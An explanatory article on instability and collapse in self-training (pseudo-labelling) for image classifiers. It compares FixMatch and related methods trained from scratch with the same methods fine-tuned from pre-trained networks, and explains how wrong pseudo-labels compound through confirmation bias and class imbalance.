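# Instability and sudden collapse in self-training: training from scratch compared with fine-tuning a pre-trained model

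## What is self-training, and what counts as instability or collapse?

In self-training, a machine-learning model learns partly from labels it produced itself. People supply a few labelled examples, the model labels a much larger set of unlabelled ones, and training continues on both sets as if every label were true. The labels the model produces are called pseudo-labels. Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, which covers methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It is attractive because images, recordings and text are plentiful, but labelling them takes human labour, and sometimes an expert's, as with medical scans.

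Some pseudo-labels can be wrong, and the model trains on those too. Its accuracy can then swing widely during training or drop suddenly. *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that image classifiers trained from scratch, meaning from random weights, gradually recovered from such drops, but pre-trained networks, which had already learned from other data, did not easily recover.

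### The basic loop

In its simplest form, self-training repeats four steps: train a model on the labelled examples, run it on the unlabelled ones, add its most confident predictions to the training set as pseudo-labels, and train again on the enlarged set.

Yarowsky applied this loop to words with two meanings in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995). The word "plant" occurred 7,538 times in the text. Yarowsky labelled 82 occurrences as living things because the word "life" appeared with them, and 106 as factories because "manufacturing" did, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on those 188 seeds picked up further clues, such as "animal" or "equipment" nearby. It then labelled the remaining occurrences, and those with a probability above a threshold joined the training set for the next round. Starting from two seed words, the method reached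 97.1% accuracy on "plant", compared with 53.1% for always choosing the more common meaning. Examples were removed from the training set if their probability later fell below the threshold, so many early mistakes disappeared. Some remained, and Yarowsky warned that a strong clue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong meaning.

The confidence threshold prevents the model from adding all its predictions to the training set at once. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that a model that labelled everything at once and retrained on the result would perform the same as before. The threshold also filters out low-confidence predictions, which are more likely to be wrong.

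Self-training goes back at least to 1965, when *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed an "untaught" machine that used its own output instead of a teacher. The machine never converged to the optimal detector, but in practice it came close. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the approach to deep neural networks, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as its first use in deep learning for images. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, Lee's pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

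### One training step of FixMatch

Much of the evidence on instability in image recognition comes from FixMatch, a method that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) introduced. Each training step uses $B$ labelled images and $\mu B$ unlabelled ones. In the standard settings $B = 64$ and $\mu = 7$, so there are 448 unlabelled images per step.

FixMatch alters images in two ways. The weak alteration, written $\alpha$, flips an image horizontally half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%. The strong alteration, written $\mathcal{A}$, distorts the image heavily, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and then blanks out a patch.

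For the labelled images the loss is the ordinary one:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is a labelled image, $p_b$ is its true label and $p_m(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's predicted probability for each class. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the model's predicted probability for that class. It is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when the model is confident and wrong.

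For each unlabelled image $u_b$, the model first makes a prediction on the weakly altered copy, $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$. The class with the highest probability, $\hat{q}_b$, becomes the pseudo-label. The model then has to predict that same class from the strongly altered copy:

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

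Here $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, usually 0.95. The factor $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the highest probability reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The total loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where $\lambda_u$ is the weight on the unlabelled loss, usually 1. The optimiser updates the network to reduce this total, and the updated network labels the next batch. A full run takes $2^{20}$ steps, a little over a million.

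Suppose the model gives the weakly altered copy of a photograph a 0.97 probability of being a cat. This exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.60 on the strongly altered copy, the loss for this image is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and the update raises that probability. If the first prediction had been 0.80, the image would have contributed nothing to the loss. The threshold uses confidence as a proxy for correctness, so a wrong prediction at 0.97 is treated the same way as a right one. If the animal is really a dog, the update makes the model more likely to call it a cat.

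A model's confidence is a fairly good stand-in for correctness when training goes well. Sohn and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 250 labels. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, about 98% of the unlabelled images passed by the end of training, and 3.5% of those had the wrong pseudo-label. With a threshold of 0.25, every image passed and 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The test error was 6.40% at the lower threshold, compared with 4.84% at the higher one.

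The sum in $\ell_u$ is divided by the size of the whole batch, including the images that fail the threshold. Early on, few predictions reach 0.95, so the unlabelled loss is small and the model learns mostly from the true labels. The unlabelled loss gains influence as the model becomes more confident, which Sohn and colleagues describe as a natural curriculum that requires nothing extra.

### Labels that change at every step and labels that stay fixed

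FixMatch, like Lee's method, generates new pseudo-labels at every step, so any change in the weights can change the labels used in the next update. A wrong label may disappear after a few steps, but it can also alter the network in a way that produces similar mistakes almost immediately.

The alternative is to fix the labels for a whole round of training. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They trained one network, the teacher, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had it label about 300 million other images. They then discarded images labelled with a confidence of 0.3 or less and balanced the classes, which gave them a set of 130 million. A second network, the student, trained on those fixed labels together with the original ones. The student then became the teacher and relabelled the images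 for a new student. The best model came after three such rounds and reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Errors can still pass from teacher to student, but the labels change only a handful of times, whereas FixMatch's can change a million times.

Xie and colleagues chose a separate teacher partly because methods in which a model labels its own training data worked less well on ImageNet in their preliminary experiments. Such a model starts producing labels early in training, when its accuracy is still low. One intermediate design is an EMA teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's.

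The same choice comes up outside image recognition. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) describes how leading speech recognition methods moved from relabelling the data once per round to labelling it continuously with a very recent version of the model. For language models, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) directly compares two approaches on mathematics problems. One updated the pseudo-labels during training, while the other used the original model's most common answer to each problem as a fixed label. The fixed labels made training significantly more stable and gave comparable performance, which is fairly good evidence that constant relabelling can itself cause instability.

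### Where training starts

A network trained from scratch begins with random weights and no useful features for telling images apart. It learns only from the few labelled images and its own pseudo-labels. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch this way.

A pre-trained network arrives with features from an earlier round of training, and fine-tuning adapts them to the new task. In supervised pre-training those features come from human labels: Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. In self-supervised pre-training the network sees images without human labels and solves a task built from the images themselves. Chen and colleagues used MoCo v2 for this. It trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph and different features for different photographs. (They call it "unsupervised" pre-training.)

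Even a pre-trained model usually has some random weights at the start. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides the network into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns features into class probabilities. The new task usually has different classes, so a randomly initialised head replaces the old one. The first predictions are therefore close to arbitrary, even if the backbone produces good features. Wang and colleagues still expected the pre-trained backbone to protect against bad pseudo-labels, and argued that self-training from scratch is easily misled, especially when there are many classes.

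Some methods add a warm-up, a short period of training on the labelled examples alone, before pseudo-labels affect training. Unlike pre-training, a warm-up uses the labels of the task at hand. Lee kept the weight of the unlabelled loss at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then raised it steadily until epoch 600. For a network that had already had unsupervised pre-training, Lee began the increase later, after 200 epochs, and finished it at epoch 800. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled data. FixMatch has no such schedule because its threshold already excludes most pseudo-labels early in training. Berrebbi and colleagues were concerned that a model would overfit a small labelled set during warm-up, and showed that speech models could use pseudo-labels from the start.

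### What an accuracy curve shows

The natural way to see instability is to plot accuracy on a held-out test set against training steps. In a healthy run, accuracy rises and then levels off, with small fluctuations.

*Fluctuation* means that the curve falls well below its earlier level and then recovers, sometimes several times. A *recoverable drop* is one such episode, in which the fall is sudden and the recovery is often much slower. Chen and colleagues saw both when they trained FixMatch from scratch on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using four labeled examples per class.

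*Divergence* means that training moves away from a good solution, usually early, so the curve never reaches a useful level. Sohn and colleagues deliberately produced a case by generating the pseudo-labels from strongly altered images instead of weakly altered ones, and the model diverged early in training.

*Collapse* is a large loss of accuracy that further training does not repair. In another of Sohn and colleagues' experiments, the model had to match its pseudo-labels on weakly altered images only. Its accuracy peaked at 45% and then progressively fell to 12%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that gives the same answer for every image scores 10%. Collapsed classifiers often give nearly the same answer for every image, but 12% accuracy is not enough to show that this one did without checking its predictions.

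A single reported score can hide instability or collapse. In Chen and colleagues' results table, FixMatch trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 has an accuracy of 50.6%, which doesn't reveal the swings in the training curve. Reporting the best checkpoint would hide a collapse, since the run that ended at 12% would be recorded as 45%. Sohn and colleagues also report their final results from a moving average of the network's weights, which tends to smooth out short-lived changes.

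Averaging over several runs can hide a failed run too. With 40 labels on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one version of FixMatch had a mean error of 7.65% over five different sets of labels, with a spread of 7.65 points. A spread as large as the mean suggests that at least one run did far worse than the others. Averaging over classes can likewise hide very low accuracy on some of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a pre-trained network, FixMatch scored 53.1% on CIFAR-100 overall but 1.0% on its 20 worst classes.

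Whether a drop in accuracy counts as recoverable or as a collapse also depends on how long training continues. FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch that adjusts its thresholds during training, lost more than 6% of its accuracy near the end of Chen and colleagues' from-scratch run. The run stopped at about a million steps, so we can't tell whether the accuracy would have recovered. Similarly, when researchers describe a fall as irreversible, they can only mean that accuracy didn't recover during the steps they ran, and they could have missed a slower recovery.

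## What happened when the same method was run from scratch and from a pre-trained network?

The claim that only networks trained from scratch recover from sudden drops comes mainly from one paper by Chen and colleagues. A second research group saw similar instability when training from scratch. The evidence that pre-trained networks fail to recover is three training curves, from runs that differed from the from-scratch runs in much more than their starting weights.

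### From scratch on CIFAR-100

For the from-scratch runs, in which accuracy swung widely but recovered, Chen and colleagues copied the settings of Sohn and colleagues, including a Wide ResNet-28-8 (an image network with 28 layers) and 400 labels. The 50.6% they report for FixMatch is probably its highest accuracy during training, so the run may have ended lower. They write that their modified version of FixMatch, which scored 56.1%, beat FixMatch's best accuracy by 10.9% in relative terms, which matches a best accuracy of 50.6%. An earlier version of the paper, *Debiased Pseudo Labeling in Self-Training* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), makes the same kind of comparison with a FixMatch score of 50.57%. The score is typical for this task, on which Sohn and colleagues averaged about 51%.

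The instability appeared in more than one group's code. In the paper that introduced FlexMatch, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already plotted FixMatch and FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 with the same network and number of labels. FixMatch's training loss fluctuated heavily there too. FlexMatch passed FixMatch's final accuracy within 50,000 steps, but its accuracy started to decline after 800,000 steps, and FixMatch's after 900,000. Zhang and colleagues attributed both declines to over-fitting. Chen and colleagues also saw FlexMatch's accuracy fall late in training.

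These late declines complicate the claim that networks trained from scratch recover. Zhang and colleagues also compared each run's best checkpoint with the median of its last 20 checkpoints, which cover roughly the final 20,000 steps. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, FlexMatch with 1,000 labels had an error of 6.7% at its best checkpoint and a median of 12.9% over the last 20. FixMatch's error on the same task rose only from 1.96% to 2.06%. So a network trained from scratch can also finish with much higher error than at its best checkpoint, depending partly on the method.

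### From a pre-trained network on eleven tasks

Chen and colleagues tested their two ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s, one supervised and one self-supervised, on eleven tasks, again with four labels per class. The tasks cover everyday objects, textures (DTD), scenes (SUN397) and finer distinctions such as bird species (CUB) and aircraft models. The labels-only baseline is the same pre-trained network fine-tuned without unlabelled images. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

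| Task | Supervised: labels only | Supervised: FixMatch | Self-supervised: labels only | Self-supervised: FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2 | 84.6 | 66.6 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 51.4 |
| SUN397 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| DTD | 47.7 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 43.9 |
| Aircraft | 25.4 | 25.2 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| CUB | 46.5 | 52.3 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
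| Flowers | 85.2 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| Pets | 78.1 | 83.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| Cars | 33.3 | 46.4 | 38.1 | 48.6 |
| Food-101 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 55.6 |

FixMatch ended below the baseline on one task with supervised pre-training (Aircraft, by 0.2 points) and on two with self-supervised pre-training (DTD, by 4 points, and CUB, by 0.7). Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds, but they used one fixed set of labelled images per dataset and gave no error bars. They also showed that labelling a different four images per class could change the accuracy on a class such as cattle from very high to very low. Only the DTD loss is therefore large enough to suggest real harm.

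These averages probably make FixMatch look more reliable than it is with untested settings. Chen and colleagues searched up to 128 combinations of settings per dataset, from four learning rates (how far each update moves the model's weights), two strengths of weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights), four confidence thresholds and four weightings of the unlabelled loss. If they chose the combination with the best result, as is usual, the table would leave out most of the runs that collapsed.

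According to Chen and colleagues, self-training is more stable with a pre-trained model as long as no serious drop occurs. The final scores fit that statement reasonably well. But they published test-accuracy curves for pre-trained networks only for runs that failed, so readers can't compare the size of the swings in an ordinary pre-trained run with the size of those in a run from scratch.

### The three runs that did not recover

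Chen and colleagues' supplement shows the failure curves for FixMatch on Aircraft with supervised pre-training, and on CUB and Food-101 with self-supervised pre-training, all with a confidence threshold of 0.7.

On Aircraft and CUB, accuracy declined and did not recover. These two cases are fairly convincing because Chen and colleagues got similar results with thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so admitting fewer pseudo-labels was not enough to prevent the decline. However, the Aircraft curve stops at 15,000 steps, while the standard length for the pre-trained runs was 40,000, so accuracy could have recovered later.

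The most dramatic failure of the three was on Food-101. Chen and colleagues call it a complete failure and attribute it to the many wrong pseudo-labels that a threshold of 0.7 lets through. For the results table they used a threshold of 0.9 on this dataset, and FixMatch then scored 36.8%, almost 4 points above the labels-only baseline. The same pre-trained network could fail or improve on the same images, apparently depending on the threshold. Food-101 is therefore good evidence that noisy pseudo-labels can ruin a pre-trained network, but it does little to show that such networks are fragile under sensible settings.

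FlexMatch is another reason not to blame pre-training alone. When run from scratch, it declined late in training, but with the pre-trained networks it finished above the labels-only baseline on all eleven tasks under both kinds of pre-training, averaging 65.4% and 64.4%. It may still have fluctuated during those runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery partly to catastrophic forgetting of the pre-trained features. The curves track only accuracy, so they can't show whether the network had lost those features or kept them but used them badly.

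### Was self-supervised pre-training worse?

FixMatch gained 6.1 points on average with supervised pre-training and 4.4 with self-supervised pre-training (MoCo v2). Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each pre-training task differs from the new one. Unlike supervised pre-training, MoCo v2 doesn't involve sorting photographs into classes, so its features are less suited to classification and start out more skewed towards some classes. The first pseudo-labels then contain more mistakes, which accumulate quickly as the model trains on them.

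This is plausible, but a rerun by the same research group casts doubt on the result it explains. The group repeated all eleven tasks for its public code library and posted the scores in an undated update, *Implementation of DebiasMatch and Debiased Self-Training*. FixMatch improved the average from 54.5% to 59.0% with supervised pre-training and from 53.2% to 60.6% with self-supervised pre-training, so the gain was now larger with self-supervised features. FixMatch fell below the baseline on three tasks with supervised pre-training (Aircraft, SUN397 and DTD) and on one with self-supervised pre-training (DTD).

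Other methods changed in the same direction. Eight existing methods appear in both sets of results, which gives 88 method-task combinations for each kind of pre-training. In the original paper, 5 of the 88 ended below the baseline with supervised pre-training and 15 with self-supervised pre-training. In the re-run, the counts were 7 and 9, respectively.

The amount of labelled data matters too. In Chen and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-100, with ten labels per class instead of four, FixMatch gains 6.3 points after supervised pre-training and 8.0 after self-supervised pre-training. If the mismatch between tasks were the main problem, it should have reduced the gain there as well. A difference of a point or two between the averages is probably too small to interpret, because even the labels-only score on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.2% to 59.4% between the two sets of supervised results.

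### How the two sets of runs differed

Starting weights were one difference among many. The settings below come from the two versions of the paper and the supplement.

| | From scratch (CIFAR-100) | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet-28-8 | ResNet-50 |
| Image size | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Batch size | 512 (64 labelled, 448 unlabelled) | 64 |
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
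| Learning rate | 0.03 | chosen from 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | chosen from 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Weight of unlabelled loss | 1 | chosen from 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 |
| Datasets with published accuracy curves | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft, CUB and Food-101 |

The difference in length matters most for recovery. A full pre-trained run is 4% as long as a from-scratch run. A recovery that took 50,000 steps would be easy to see on the from-scratch curve, but a pre-trained run would end before the recovery was complete. A pre-trained network that dropped at step 30,000 also had few steps left, and its updates in those steps were smaller because both groups of runs reduced the learning rate during training.

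Batch size widens the gap. The network trained from scratch processed about 512 million images, counting repeats. At 64 images per step, a pre-trained network processed about 2.6 million, or 200 times fewer. The real ratio may be smaller, because Chen and colleagues took their batch size from Su, Cheng and Maji (2021), *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification*, where FixMatch used 64 labelled images plus 320 unlabelled ones. If their 64 also excludes unlabelled images, the ratio is about 33. Small batches also make each update noisier, which could cause drops regardless of how the network started.

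Su and colleagues found that the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were crucial for FixMatch. A difference in implementation also complicates their comparison of starting points. They used one implementation for the reported from-scratch results and another for the pre-trained ones, choosing whichever worked better in each setting.

The datasets also differ. Chen and colleagues published a from-scratch accuracy curve for CIFAR-100 and pre-trained curves for three other datasets, so the two can't be compared directly on any one dataset. Aircraft and CUB require a model to separate very similar classes from four examples each, and FixMatch might have declined on them from any start. *Streaming Self-Training via Domain-Agnostic Unlabeled Images* (2021) includes a test that weakly supports this possibility. With FixMatch run from scratch with 20 labels per class and no tuning, accuracy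 rose only from 44.0% to 44.9% on CUB and fell from 45.5% to 43.2% on Flowers. However, the unlabelled images came from a different distribution, which alone could account for the poor results.

On CIFAR-100, where final scores exist for both starting points, FixMatch scored similarly from scratch (50.6%), after supervised pre-training (53.1%) and after self-supervised pre-training (51.4%). The pre-trained networks reached their scores in far fewer steps, and neither ended in collapse.

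### Closer comparisons from other groups

In *SelfMatch*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2021) came closer to changing only the starting weights. They pre-trained a network on CIFAR-10 without labels, using SimCLR, a method similar to MoCo v2. They then fine-tuned it with FixMatch at the usual threshold (0.95) and batch size. With 40 labels, accuracy averaged 93.2% over three runs, with a spread of 1.1 points. FixMatch from scratch averaged 86.2%, with a spread of 3.4 points. With 4,000 labels, the difference in accuracy shrank to 0.2 points.

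The pre-trained network also learned faster, passing 90% after about ten epochs with 40 labels, and Kim and colleagues reported no collapse. Their comparison isn't fully controlled, because they used a ResNet-34, while their from-scratch score and its spread are identical to those Sohn and colleagues had published for a Wide ResNet. CIFAR-10 is also an easy dataset, and the network was pre-trained on the same images, so there was no shift between old and new data as there was for the ImageNet networks. But the result shows that FixMatch can work well from a pre-trained network with its standard settings, and that results can vary less from run to run.

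*A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* (2024) isolated the effect of the starting weights more directly, though with a method that trains in rounds. A pre-trained and fine-tuned teacher produced pseudo-labels for a student. When the student started from random weights, its accuracy fell sharply in the first round, improved gradually in later rounds and settled at a poor level. A student that started from pre-trained weights improved on the fine-tuned model. The paper suggests that pseudo-labels are an inefficient way to pass on what the teacher learned in pre-training, so a student starting from random weights loses much of it.

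This is nearly the reverse of what Chen and colleagues describe, because here the random start led to the lasting loss. The two results are compatible, since a student trained in rounds doesn't change its own labels at every step as FixMatch does. Together they suggest that whether a drop lasts depends on both the starting weights and how the method uses pseudo-labels.

### What a controlled comparison would need

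Two of Chen and colleagues' findings don't depend on the from-scratch and pre-trained runs being matched. First, FixMatch fluctuates heavily when trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, which Zhang and colleagues' curves independently support. Second, FixMatch can lose accuracy when it starts from a pre-trained network and fail to regain it before training ends, as it did on Aircraft and CUB. This is fairly clearly not the usual outcome, since FixMatch finished above the labels-only baseline on most of the eleven tasks in both sets of results.

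The evidence doesn't establish that pre-training prevented recovery. The shorter runs, smaller batches or harder datasets could each explain some or all of the difference. The library re-run doesn't settle this, because it reports final accuracies without training curves and still listed from-scratch code and results as work to be done.

A controlled experiment would use one network, such as ResNet-50, and start it from random weights, supervised ImageNet weights and self-supervised ImageNet weights. Every run would use the same labelled and unlabelled images, image size, batch composition, threshold and number of steps. Adding a network pre-trained without labels on the task's own images would help separate the effect of good starting features from the effect of having seen ImageNet. Each condition would need several labelled subsets and seeds, and the researchers would have to publish every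 curve, including those from settings they rejected.

The learning rate is harder to hold fixed. A rate that suits random weights may be high enough to damage pre-trained features, while a lower rate may barely train a random network. The fairest solution is probably to run every starting point at every learning rate and report all the results. If pre-trained networks recovered at all but the highest rates, the learning rate would explain the failures better than the starting point would.

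Even then, the drops might differ in size and timing, which would make the recoveries hard to compare. Researchers could instead cause the drop themselves. Once the networks had reached the same accuracy, they would replace a fixed share of the pseudo-labels with wrong ones for a few hundred steps, then restore normal training and count the steps each network took to return to its earlier accuracy. A failure to recover would be weak evidence unless the run had continued for several times as long as the slowest recovery seen from scratch.

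## How do a model's own labels make its errors grow?

A wrong pseudo-label can lead to more wrong labels, unlike a wrong human label, which stays a single error however long training lasts. This is because the network that learned from the wrong pseudo-label goes on to label more images. It can happen whether training starts from random or pre-trained weights, and it depends largely on how accurate the pseudo-labels are within each class.

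### Confirmation bias

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. Suppose, as in the FixMatch example, that the network labels a dog as a cat and trains on that label. The network uses the same weights for every image, so the update also raises the probability it assigns to "cat" for similar dogs. It then labels more dogs as cats, with higher confidence, and trains on those labels.

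Only the true labels can contradict the mistake, and there may be few of them. Arazo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that updated its pseudo-labels after every epoch. With 4,000 labelled images the error was 11.4%, but with 500 it was 52.4%. Networks trained on the labelled images alone had errors of 19.3% and 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels helped in the first case and probably did harm in the second. (The comparison is rough, because the labels-only networks had extra protection against overfitting.)

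The network also became surer of its mistakes. For the images it got wrong, Arazo and colleagues averaged this measure of certainty:

$$r = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \ln h_c$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $h_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With ten classes, $r$ is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability, and 4.15 if it gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The measure rose sharply during training.

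With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, only about one image per batch had a true label. When Arazo and colleagues put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch, the error fell from 52.4% to 35.1%. They used the same 500 labels, so this is good evidence that errors grow partly because pseudo-labels outweigh true labels in the updates, and not only because true labels are scarce.

Mistakes made early in training seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that extra pseudo-labels helped more when added early, and suggests that most overfitting to wrong labels may happen then.

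### Which classes start badly

Chen and colleagues measure bias separately for each class. Let $M(f)$ be the set of images that a pseudo-labeller $f$ gets wrong, and let $P^k$ be the distribution of images in class $k$. The bias is then a list of $K$ error rates, one per class:

$$\mathcal{B}(f) = \{P^k(M(f))\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

They split it into two parts:

$$\text{data bias} = \mathcal{B}\big(f(\hat{P}_n, \psi_0)\big) - \mathcal{B}(f^*)$$

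$$\text{training bias} = \mathcal{B}\big(f(\hat{P}_n, \psi_0, S)\big) - \mathcal{B}\big(f(\hat{P}_n, \psi_0)\big)$$

Here $\hat{P}_n$ stands for the $n$ labelled images, $\psi_0$ for the starting weights, $S$ for the self-training method and $f^*$ for the true labelling, which has no errors. Data bias is therefore the error rate in each class before self-training. Training bias is the change in that rate that self-training causes, and it is negative for a class that improves.

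The choice of labelled images affects data bias because some images lie close to the true boundary between classes and others lie far from it. With only four labelled images per class, the learned boundary can end up well inside the region that belongs to one class. This is why accuracy on cattle changed so much when Chen and colleagues used a different set of four.

Pre-trained features also affect which classes a model favours. With the same labelled images, the supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s favoured different classes, although both were pre-trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pre-training make a network attend to different aspects of an image. Pre-training can therefore raise average accuracy and still leave a model with low initial accuracy on particular classes.

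In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's predictions were skewed even when every class was equally common. CLIP is pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and can classify a photograph by matching it to a class name. On ImageNet, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contained. The skew existed before any self-training, since CLIP had not trained on its own labels for these images. The classes it rarely predicted tended to have close look-alikes.

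FixMatch's errors on CIFAR-10 were also systematic. For example, it often labelled ships as planes. The network learns a wrong rule from errors that repeat in one direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out during training.

### Strong classes gain and weak classes disappear

On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FixMatch raised accuracy on some classes from 60% to 80% and lowered it on others from 15% to 0%. Chen and colleagues call the error before self-training "data bias" and the change in error afterwards "training bias". The improving classes had a data bias of 40 points and a training bias of −20, while the declining classes had a data bias of 85 points and a training bias of +15. They call this widening gap the Matthew effect. It occurs because training on pseudo-labels helps the stronger classes, where the labels are mostly right, and hurts the weaker ones, where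 they are mostly wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tracked how unevenly the supervised pre-trained ResNet-50 spread its predictions over a validation set with equally common classes:

$$I = \frac{\max_c N(c)}{\min_{c'} N(c')}$$

$N(c)$ is the number of images that the network assigns to class $c$. The ratio rose quickly and became infinite after about 5,000 of the 40,000 steps. It becomes infinite when even one class has no predictions, so it can't show how many classes had disappeared.

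Measured by accuracy, the damage was wider. The worst 10 classes averaged 0.3% and the worst 20 averaged 1.0%. Overall accuracy was 53.1%, so the other 80 classes must have averaged about 66%. Choosing the worst classes afterwards always gives a low figure, but a modified version of FixMatch that started from the same pre-trained network reached 34.5% on its own worst 20 classes, so the near-total failure was not inevitable with four labels per class.

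A class that starts with low accuracy may stay there or get worse, depending on how many labels it has. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 with MixMatch, which makes a pseudo-label by averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of an image. With 25 labels in every class, accuracy on automobiles started high and improved, while accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low. When they cut the labels to 12 in half of the classes, including dogs, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

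### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a classifier has to separate 100 images of class A from 100 of class B. It labels 90 of the A images correctly, but it also labels 60 of the B images as A. It therefore gives 150 images the pseudo-label A and 50 the pseudo-label B, although the classes are equally common.

A new classifier trained on these labels learns that A is three times as common as B. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

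$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)} + \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the image $x$, and the second reflects how common the classes are. The second term is $\ln(100/100) = 0$ with the true labels and $\ln(150/50) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ with the pseudo-labels. If the classifier learns the whole imbalance and the evidence stays the same, the log-odds of A rise by 1.10 for every image.

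For example, suppose the classifier had correctly labelled an image of B, with a 0.70 probability of being B. The image's log-odds of being A rise from −0.85 to +0.25, so the classifier now labels it A. The same happens to every image that had a probability of B between 0.50 and 0.75.

Suppose this range contains 15 of the 40 correctly labelled B images and 5 of the 10 mislabelled A images. Flipping them changes the pseudo-labels to 170 A and 30 B. The total shift grows to $\ln(170/30) \approx 1.73$, enough to flip images whose original probability of B was as high as 0.85. If this flips another 10 B images and 3 A images, the counts become 183 A and 17 B.

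| Round | Labelled A | Labelled B | A images correct | B images correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 170 | 30 | 95 | 25 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 183 | 17 | 98 | 15 | 56.5% |

Accuracy on A rises while accuracy on B falls, as in Chen and colleagues' results. But the loop can stop before B disappears. If no image had a probability of B between 0.75 and 0.85, the larger shift would have flipped no labels, and they would have settled at 170 to 30.

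A real network would probably learn only part of the imbalance, because the true labels counteract it. This effect may be weak with four labelled images per class, since the network soon fits them and they then contribute little to the updates. The example also leaves out some of the damage, because a network that trains on 60 images of B labelled as A will start to associate B's features with A, which changes the evidence term too.

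### Why a confidence threshold lets errors through

A confidence threshold, which is meant to reject doubtful labels, can fail to stop this loop because the shift also changes the network's confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the accepted labels have the same three-to-one imbalance. After a shift of $\ln 3$, an image needs an original probability of only 0.86 to pass as A, but 0.98 to pass as B. If the network had wrongly labelled a B image as A with a probability of 0.90, the threshold would have rejected it before the shift. After the shift, the probability is 0.96, so the image joins the training set with the wrong label.

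A network can be confident in many labels that are wrong. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run from a supervised pre-trained network, FixMatch used more than 70% of the unlabelled images on average, but the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on those images fell below 60%. The lowest threshold they considered was 0.7, so the network was at least 70% confident in every label it accepted. In Sohn and colleagues' from-scratch run on CIFAR-10, only 3.5% of the accepted labels were wrong. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to pre-training, but confidence clearly predicts correctness much less well in some runs than in others.

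Raising the confidence threshold can even increase the imbalance between classes, as Wang, Wu and colleagues found with CLIP. This is probably because most high-confidence labels go to classes with few close look-alikes.

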